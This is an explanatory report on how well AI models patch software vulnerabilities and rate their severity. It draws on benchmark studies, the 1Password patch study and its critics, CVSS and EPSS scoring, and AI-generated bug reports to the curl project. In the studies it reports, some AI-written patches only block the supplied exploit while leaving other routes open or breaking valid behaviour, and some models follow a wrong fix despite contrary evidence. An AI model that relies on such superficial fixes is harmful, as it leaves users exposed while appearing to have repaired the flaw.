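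One of their examples is a bug in PHP's range function, which lists the values between two endpoints. The function crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other an array. PHP's developers corrected the condition that decides how to treat mixed endpoints. A more defensive patch could instead raise an error just before the crash, unless both endpoints were text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests. But range should also accept a number paired with a numeral written as text, such as 9.9 and '0', which the defensive patch rejects. Only the test that the developers added with their fix distinguishes the two patches.

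Le and colleagues ran each PoC ten times, in case the flaw depended on timing. They then ran the project's older tests and the developers' new ones:

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the older tests | Passed the developers' new tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

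Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in 101 of the 112 cases, but 33 of those 101 patches failed the developers' tests. The older tests would have caught few of the 33.

Le and colleagues' figures show that the models gained 16.9 percentage points on the developers' tests and 12.5 on stopping crashes. They nevertheless write that the models improved much more slowly on the developers' tests, which is true only if progress is measured as the share of remaining failures that a newer model eliminates. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* also found substantial progress by a strict standard. On 63 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, agents produced 33 correct patches in 2025, and the best agents produced about 45 in early 2026.

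Giving the patching model the exploit mainly helped it stop the crash. For 62 bugs in Go programs, Le and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.0's patches with and without access to the PoC's source code. With the PoC, the number of patches that stopped the crash rose from 43 to 59, while the number that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. They ran each condition only once, so the second increase could be due to chance. The first increase is much larger, and suggests that a readable exploit helps a model more with stopping the crash than with repairing the code.

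A correct patch can fail the developers' test. In one of Le and colleagues' cases, an agent wrote a correct fix and also improved a test file. The developers' test changed the same file, so the grader couldn't add the test and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run, and the researchers now restore the original test files before grading.

A test can also fail a working fix because it checks for one particular repair. PatchEval, the benchmark from *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2025), had this problem. Its developers revised the tests in July 2026 so that any patch that removed the vulnerability could pass. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 193 of the 230 revised tasks.

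### Six complicated flaws and 6,480 patches

*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, August 2026) is the most widely reported study of AI-written patches. It comes from 1Password, which makes a password manager, and covers patches for six vulnerabilities, in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, Exim, ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. The researchers chose flaws whose official fixes had changed several files, functions or code paths. All six had become public between late March and mid-May. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that models may have memorised the fixes for older flaws.

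The two models were ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with the settings their developers offer for security work. They worked in three modes: writing a patch in one go, improving it with feedback from a validator, or exploring freely. For each flaw, the researchers also wrote nine prompts, which varied in style and in how complete and correct their information was. Each model made 20 attempts at every combination of mode and prompt, which gave 6,480 patches. The researchers set aside 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the official fix.

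Mierczuk and colleagues used the third and strictest standard, counting a patch as successful only if it closed all known exploit paths and made no erroneous changes to the program's behaviour. According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0% of the patches succeeded. Another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed something else, for example by rejecting valid input along with malicious input. The other 53.9% left the flaw unresolved, introduced a new vulnerability, or both.

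In the revised edition of the paper, 51.5% of patches left the flaw unresolved and 4.5% introduced new vulnerabilities, according to 山下 (2026) in *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*.

More than a third of the patches that did fix the flaw were fragile. Spring AI, a library for building AI applications, passed user input to a component that could run code hidden in that input. The models often neutralised certain characters in the input, but replacing the component with a restricted one would have been a sounder fix. Their patches may have blocked every known attack, but someone could still find an input that gets past the filter.

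### Trail of Bits' reply

In September, the security company Trail of Bits called the study misleading. According to Wheeler's summary of its review, some prompts had told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbidden them to test their work, and the models had used only their default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit, but said this figure far overstated the repair rate because blocking an exploit isn't a full fix.

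The figures of 26% and 86% therefore don't contradict each other. Shen and colleagues and Le and colleagues also found much lower success rates when they applied stricter standards:

| Standard | PatchBench, best three agents | Le and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | 1Password's patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks the supplied exploit | Over 97% | 90.2% | 86% |
| Also blocks other known routes | 75–82% | Not tested separately | 48.5% |
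| Also preserves intended behaviour | About half | 60.7% | 26.0% |

The 48.5% counts all patches except the 51.5% that left the original flaw unresolved. If the 86% held for all of 1Password's patches, more than a third of them would have blocked the supplied exploit but left another known route open. This estimate is rough because Trail of Bits' figure covers about half as many patches as 1Password's.

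The excluded attempts explain little of the gap. Trail of Bits also left out patches that seemed to use the official fix. Even if all 400 attempts that 1Password excluded had been perfect, including them would have raised its success rate only from 26% to about 31%.

Bad prompts don't explain much of it either. When 1Password gave the models only verified information, 31% of patches succeeded, compared with 15% when the information about the cause or the fix was wrong. Trail of Bits' objection still applies to quoting the 26% average as a measure of what the models can do, because that average depends on how many misleading prompts the researchers included. It's harder to say how much the bans on testing and the default reasoning settings lowered the results.

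山下 reports that 24.7% of patches succeeded when the prompt suggested no fix, but only 7.4% when it suggested a plausible but wrong one. Models sometimes followed the wrong suggestion even after finding evidence against it with their own tools. In a dispute, the accusing model may supply the diagnosis, and a mistaken one could lead to a bad patch even if the exploit is genuine.

### Doubts about the grades

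The 26% may be inaccurate even by 1Password's own standard. ChatGPT and Claude graded every patch, including their own, and 1Password averaged the two grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes the paper as reporting that the automated grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. Some of the mismatches may have been minor, since there were five possible grades, but the automated grades are still a weak basis for a percentage with a decimal place.

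The best-documented grading errors made the models look too good. The Linux developers' first fix for the kernel flaw contained a small mistake, which they corrected in their next change. The graders used the uncorrected version as their reference answer. According to flyingpenguin, 248 of 783 patches for this flaw repeated the mistake, and the graders caught only 24 of them. The graders also passed many Chrome patches that had moved the flaw to another part of the code instead of removing it. These examples suggest that the true success rate could be below 26%, though other errors may have made the models look worse than they were.

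Both sides had something at stake. Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a project to repair open-source software, and the 1Password paper criticised two of that project's patches. Hussain (2026) reports in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that the paper's three authors had all previously worked at Trail of Bits. Hussain, who also used to work there, faults the paper for arithmetic errors and for overlooking earlier research such as Meta's benchmark.

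1Password revised the paper on 26 October and kept the 26.0% figure. Hoodlet was not an author of the changes. The new title specifies "complex, novel vulnerabilities", a qualification that many news reports had left out. 1Password says it wanted to model the constraints developers plausibly face, including default settings, cost limits and wrong information. It acknowledges feedback that these constraints may have held the models back, and says a useful next question is whether stronger verification would change the results. It has released all 6,480 patches, so critics can regrade them.

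Anthropic advised 1Password to verify patches by running them rather than reading them, and to leave the final review to experts. The experts' time may be the main expense. 1Password's models wrote and graded a patch for two to three dollars, but Mierczuk and colleagues argue that a person who understands the code well enough to approve a patch could often have written one.

### When the official fix is wrong

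The 1Password study didn't measure how often people write a complete fix at the first attempt, so its 26% can't be compared with a human rate. The Linux developers' mistake shows that official fixes can be wrong too, which is a problem for a judge who treats one as the correct answer. Shen and colleagues checked every official fix before using it in PatchBench and discarded tasks in which the fix hadn't removed the root cause.

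*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes official patches that did worse than some AI-written ones at fixing flaws where a program fails to check a user's permissions. One official patch didn't block the known exploit. Another, for a 2023 flaw in Apache InLong, protected one way of deleting data but left a related "force delete" operation open. Some of the models' patches happened to protect both, although nobody had told the models to look for a second route. The researchers confirmed that an exploit still worked through the unprotected operation and reported it to Apache, which released a patch in June 2026.

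## Arguing about rarity, severity and cost

Two models can agree that an exploit works and that a patch would stop it, but still disagree about whether the flaw matters. The defending model may argue that the attack rarely succeeds, or that few computers are exposed to it.

Two Windows flaws that Microsoft patched in April 2026 could prompt these arguments. Its engineers found both with MDASH, the system in which AI agents debate a finding before trying to exploit it.

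The timing flaw, CVE-2026-33827, is in the part of Windows that handles network traffic. An attacker could use it to run code on someone else's computer without logging in, but only if Windows happens to do certain things in the wrong order (a race condition). The attacker also has to prepare the target beforehand, according to Microsoft's *Windows TCP/IP Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026).

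The VPN flaw, CVE-2026-33824, is in the service that sets up encrypted connections between computers. Exploiting it requires no lucky timing, but only computers configured to accept such connections are vulnerable. Microsoft says that running the service alone doesn't make a computer vulnerable, and lists several kinds of VPN setup that are exposed in their typical configurations.

Microsoft gave both flaws its top severity rating, Critical, and rated their exploitation "less likely" in the same advisories. It acknowledges that the timing window is narrow, but points out that an attacker can reach the flaw remotely and may be able to manipulate kernel memory.

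Even the conditions for an attack can be unclear. Microsoft's advisory on the timing flaw describes a packet sent over IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, to a computer that uses IPsec encryption. Its blog post a month later describes IPv4 packets and doesn't mention IPsec for this flaw, so two models could both cite Microsoft and disagree about which computers are at risk.

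### How often the attacker can try

Suppose an attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. A defending model could fairly call that rare. But if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^n, or about 63% for 10,000 attempts and 99.3% for 50,000.

An attacker who can try 100 times a second will make 50,000 attempts in just over eight minutes. At one attempt a minute, it would take about five weeks. If every failure crashed the target and its owner restarted it once a day, it would take 137 years, and someone would probably notice the repeated crashes. What counts as "rare" therefore depends on how often the attacker can try, which nobody can determine from the flawed code alone.

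An attacker who doesn't care which computer they break into can also try many computers once each. With 50,000 computers, the attacker could expect to break into five, even though each owner faced only a 0.01% risk.

The calculation doesn't apply when a flaw is rare because few computers have the vulnerable configuration, as with the VPN flaw. If one computer in 10,000 has that configuration, 50,000 attempts against a computer without it will all fail. Repetition helps only if the attacker moves on to other computers. A model's estimate of "one in 10,000" therefore has to make clear whether it refers to attempts or computers.

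A low success rate also makes an exploit harder to demonstrate. If an exploit works once in 10,000 tries on average and a judge runs it 1,000 times, there is a 90% chance that every run will fail. The judge would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it work.

### Scoring severity

The usual way to score severity is CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. A rater chooses a value for each of eight metrics, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much private data the attack could expose. A fixed formula turns these choices into a score from 0 to 10. Scores up to 3.9 are low, up to 6.9 medium, up to 8.9 high, and above that critical.

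The timing flaw scores 8.1 and the VPN flaw scores 9.8, according to Microsoft's *Windows Internet Key Exchange (IKE) Service Extensions Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). The two flaws differ on only one of the eight metrics, attack complexity, which Microsoft rated high for the timing flaw and low for the VPN flaw. High and low are the only options, so an attack that works once in a hundred attempts could get the same score as one that works once in a hundred million. An 8.1 is only "high" on the CVSS scale, so Microsoft's Critical label for the timing flaw doesn't follow from the score.

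The VPN flaw requires a particular configuration, but this did not lower its published CVSS score of 9.8. Organisations can adjust CVSS scores to suit their own systems, but the published score is the same for a VPN server and for a laptop that never accepts VPN connections.

Experts often choose different values for the same flaw. NIST checks ratings by other organisations, including VulnCheck, a company that tracks the exploitation of flaws. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 06/13/2026* (2026) covers 40 flaws, each rated on eight metrics. NIST and VulnCheck agreed on 270 of the 320 values, or 84.4%. If the disagreements had fallen at random, the two would have agreed on all eight metrics for only about a quarter of the flaws. In one case, VulnCheck decided that an attacker already on the machine needed no special privileges, while NIST thought that being on the machine usually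 implies having some.

Some developers don't use CVSS scores at all. The curl project, which maintains the data-transfer program, instead assigns each flaw one of four severity levels. Its lead developer explains that this is because the project's developers "basically don't believe in CVSS scoring" (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

### Models that overrate flaws

Language models have rated severity poorly in tests so far. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 240 reports from Huntr, which pays people for finding flaws. The vendor and the person who found each flaw had already agreed on its CVSS rating. The best models chose the right level for 49.6% of the reports, while answering "medium" every time would have been right for 39.2%. Extra training raised one small model's score to 56.3%, but the researchers picked its settings using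 the same 240 reports, so that figure is probably too high.

The models were old ones, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and newer ones may do better. They tended to overrate severity, and each did so for at least 45% of the reports however the researchers worded the prompt. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

Feng and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model can justify a high score by thinking of just one plausible way to do serious harm, but to justify a low score it has to be confident that no worse attack exists. Reports rarely give enough information for that. The defending model in a dispute about safety has the same difficulty.

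The way people write reports also encourages high scores. They usually earn more for reporting severe flaws, so they write about what a flaw "could lead to", but CVSS is meant to rate only the harm that a report substantiates. One report showed that a user could change an account's email address without entering a password. Feng and colleagues separately tried a more capable model, which inferred that an attacker could take over the account, although the report never claimed this, and scored the flaw 6.1. After the researchers rewrote the report to separate the reporter's claims from the observed effect, the same model scored it 4.2. They tried this on only four reports, and the two published human ratings disagreed for three of them.

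Some mistakes were arithmetic. Two models chose a set of values that should produce a score of 10.0 but reported 9.8. A program can apply the formula without error, so the models need to argue only about the eight values.

Feng and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which GPT-5 matched about 79% of the published values for over 31,000 flaws. That isn't far below the 84.4% agreement between NIST and VulnCheck, although the flaws were different. So some of the model's apparent errors may be ordinary differences of opinion. The review *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026) points out that a model can match published scores without judging severity any better than a human analyst. It also found that models were even weaker at predicting exploitation.

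Models that rate code without a report have even less information. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and Gourley, 2026), a study with the network equipment company Cisco, tested how well models predict CVSS scores from snippets of C and C++. A model small enough for a company to run on its own machines came close to the best cloud model. But a snippet from the Windows VPN service wouldn't show which computers accept connections from strangers, so any model would have to guess.

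### Forecasting attacks

A CVSS score rates a flaw's severity, not how likely an attack is. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, publishes a separate Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that somebody will exploit each flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST updates these estimates daily, using information such as the flaw's age, any public exploit code and mentions online.

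CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. It also uses a decision tree called SSVC to recommend how urgently to act on a flaw. The recommendation depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw, how much control an attack gives, what harm it could do to the organisation and the public, and whether attackers can automate it. The last factor is the closest to how often an attacker can try. According to a database page titled *CVE-2026-33827*, CISA decided that attackers couldn't automate an attack on the timing flaw. It reached the opposite decision for the VPN flaw.

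In June 2026, EPSS put the chance that the VPN flaw would be exploited at 0.1%, lower than for about three quarters of all flaws, according to a page in the same database, *CVE-2026-33824*. The forecast for the timing flaw was higher, at 0.63%, though that figure may be from a different date. At the end of July, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that attackers were exploiting the VPN flaw, according to SecurityWeek (2026). CISA (2026) added it to the catalogue on 18 August, and NVD's *CVE-2026-33824 Detail* lists a deadline of 21 August for federal agencies to deal with it. By the end of August, the EPSS forecast had risen to 73%, according to SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-33824*.

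A single attack can't show that EPSS and Microsoft were both wrong. If 10,000 flaws each have a true 0.1% chance of exploitation in the next month, attackers will exploit about ten of them. The June forecast also covered only 30 days, so it may have expired before the attacks began. The 73% is little evidence in EPSS's favor, though, because it came after CISA had confirmed the attacks.

Such forecasts can be judged fairly only across many flaws. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and an academic scoring model on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months. The systems agreed very little about which flaws mattered most. Fewer than 20% of the flaws that entered CISA's catalogue had ever had an EPSS forecast above 50% before they were added.

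Counting an exploited flaw as a miss if its forecast was below 50% is a harsh test, because exploitation is uncommon and even a perfect forecaster would seldom give a flaw more than a 50% chance. If attackers exploit one in 20 of the flaws with a 5% forecast, the forecasts are accurate, yet every exploited flaw in that group would count as a miss. It would be more informative to compare the forecast for each group of flaws with the share that attackers later exploited. But an organisation that waited for a 50% forecast before installing updates would have been too late for most of the exploited flaws.

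CVSS and EPSS scores can differ without either being wrong, because CVSS measures severity and EPSS estimates the likelihood of exploitation. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes an earlier study of about 132,000 CVSS scores and 270,000 EPSS records, which found no clear relationship between the two. Two models that cite different systems may therefore both be reading their sources correctly.

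### Why 1.4% doesn't settle a case

A defending model might cite a simpler statistic. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck identified 495 flaws that attackers had newly exploited, equal to about 1.4% of the flaws published in that period (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). The proportion was similar for flaws that people had found with the help of AI, where attackers had exploited 14 out of 1,061.

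The 1.4% isn't the chance that attackers will eventually exploit a newly published flaw. The 495 include flaws from earlier years, and many flaws published in 2026 are too new for anyone to know whether attackers will exploit them. Among the flaws that attackers did exploit, the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days. The percentage has fallen from 2.7% in late 2023 mainly because people now publish many more flaws. VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%.

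Nobody sees every attack, either. VulnCheck runs vulnerable computers as decoys, and attackers exploited 61 of the 495 flaws on them. CISA's free catalogue of exploited flaws had listed only 12 of those 61. VulnCheck sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in finding gaps in the catalogue, but the gap shows that a flaw's absence from CISA's list is weak evidence that attackers have ignored it.

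Even an exact average wouldn't settle an argument about one flaw, because the two models usually know more about the flaw than that it has a CVE number. Suppose that 1.4% of all flaws get exploited, and that flaws allowing remote attacks without a login are 20 times as common among exploited flaws as among the rest. A flaw that allows such an attack would then have about a 22% chance of being exploited. The factor of 20 is made up, but the models could look for the real one in past data. They would then be arguing about which group of flaws is the right comparison.

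The lack of a public exploit isn't reassuring either. VulnCheck's *2026 Exploit Intelligence Report* (2026) found that a third of the 2025 flaws known to have been used in ransomware attacks had no public or commercial exploit as of January 2026.

### Bug or vulnerability?

In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner service sent curl's maintainers 45 alleged vulnerabilities in a single batch, together with programs to reproduce them. Anthropic's analysis had rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. The maintainers reached these verdicts (Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*):

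| Verdict | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Just a bug | 36 |
| Not even a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The AI found something worth fixing in 41 of the 45 cases, but the maintainers considered only 11% of the findings to be vulnerabilities. In a talk a month earlier, Stenberg had described AI-written reports as "Polished, professional, often wrong about security". The one finding he calls completely wrong advised replacing curl's correct behaviour with a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

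Earlier in 2026, about 43% of vulnerability reports to curl had turned out to be just bugs, compared with 80% of this batch. Part of the increase comes from the maintainers' decision to raise the bar for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of these findings might have counted as vulnerabilities a year before.

Other reviews had similar results. In June, a security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl in a project with OpenAI and listed 22 issues. Stenberg (2026) reported in his weekly email of 12 June that the curl project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. Maintainers can also find it hard to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. In April, Stenberg (2026) confirmed a vulnerability, then decided the same afternoon that it was "just a bug".

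Many of the disputed reports involve strange combinations of curl's options that no real application is likely to use. Rarity is a stronger argument here than in the TensorFlow Lite case, where the claim was that a negative index would almost never occur, because an attacker who writes the model file can choose the index. With curl, the application's developer usually chooses the options, so an attacker can't just select a dangerous combination. Stenberg estimates that curl's library has 30 billion installations, so an application that uses the combination may exist, but the accusing model should have to find and name it.

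The two sides may also define "vulnerability" differently. Stenberg wants to reject reports of problems that don't hurt any users or existing applications, but some of those problems could still be vulnerabilities under CERT/CC's broader definition.

The CVE catalogue has a "disputed" tag for entries where somebody, often the vendor, denies that the problem is a vulnerability. The tag doesn't settle the disagreement, and the entry stays in the catalogue. Refusing to issue a CVE number may not end the argument either. Stenberg says curl can't ignore genuine low-severity vulnerabilities, because the CVE programme has an appeals process and somebody else would then issue the number.

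Since 26 October, the curl project has held most of these arguments in public. People use its open issue tracker to report flaws of low or medium severity, and anyone can comment there before the maintainers decide. The maintainers can reconsider if someone later makes a convincing objection. This is close to a debate in which the maintainers are the judge, except that they are also defending their own code.

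### Reasons not to fix a flaw

In 2026, a large US power infrastructure company asked curl's developers to update the file libcurl.dll on its Windows computers. A vulnerability scanner had found that the file contained an old version of curl's library with several publicly known flaws. Stenberg refused because an unknown application had installed the file, and only that application's developers knew exactly how they had built it. He argued that replacing it with the wrong version would almost certainly crash the application or make it behave unpredictably. He advised the company to find out which application used the file, so that its developers could supply an update.

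Much of this dispute concerns facts. The company could identify the application and try a newer library on a spare machine. A security researcher could check whether an attacker can reach the old flaws through that application. But if the update carried a 1% risk of an outage and prevented a 1% risk of a break-in, the company would still have to decide which would be worse, and the answer might differ for a power company and a photo-sharing app.

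Users of the software with the VPN flaw faced a smaller version of this choice. Microsoft advised those who couldn't install the update immediately to block the relevant network traffic or accept it only from known addresses. A company whose employees connect from hotels can't list their addresses in advance, so it would have to choose between leaving the flaw exposed and locking those employees out.

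Arguments about speed are easier to check. In 2026 curl's developers began running automated performance tests, initially 24, every 20 minutes. They soon found that a change meant to reduce the number of memory requests had also enlarged an important data structure. These tests could also show how much a security check would slow curl down, though their results vary because they run on Stenberg's own computer.

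Maintainers' time is often the scarcest resource. By May 2026, curl was receiving vulnerability reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026), as quoted in Willison's *26th May 2026*. Contrast Security, a company quoted in Stenberg's October talk, gives the example of a scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, before any fixes.

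Curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July so that they could rest. The main objection was that curl is authorised to issue CVE numbers, and organisations with that authority must respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg replied that in an emergency the organisation above curl could issue a number instead, and that the risk was minimal.

No emergency occurred, and Stenberg reports that the maintainers came back refreshed. But one quiet month is weak evidence about the risk. Before October 2026, curl had published only two high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021, or about one every three years. At that rate, roughly 97% of months would pass without one, whether or not anybody was accepting reports. Somebody did report a high-severity flaw in time for the October release. If that report had come in early July, it could have waited for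 weeks.

Stenberg acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether attackers gained an advantage during the break. Evidence of attacks from that month may still emerge, but it wouldn't show whether the break was a mistake, because without a break, exhausted maintainers might have missed the same flaw or quit the project. People who agreed on how likely each of these outcomes was could still disagree about how much risk volunteers may impose on users to get a month's rest.

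Discussing minor flaws in public involves a similar trade-off. Stenberg accepts that it gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, so he limits the policy to flaws of low and medium severity. Critics worried that people would post serious flaws publicly by mistake. He considers this unlikely because reporters almost never understate a flaw's severity, and Feng and colleagues' models also tend to overrate flaws. The maintainers can test his prediction by counting how many public reports turn out to describe serious flaws, but they would still have to decide how many such mistakes are too many.
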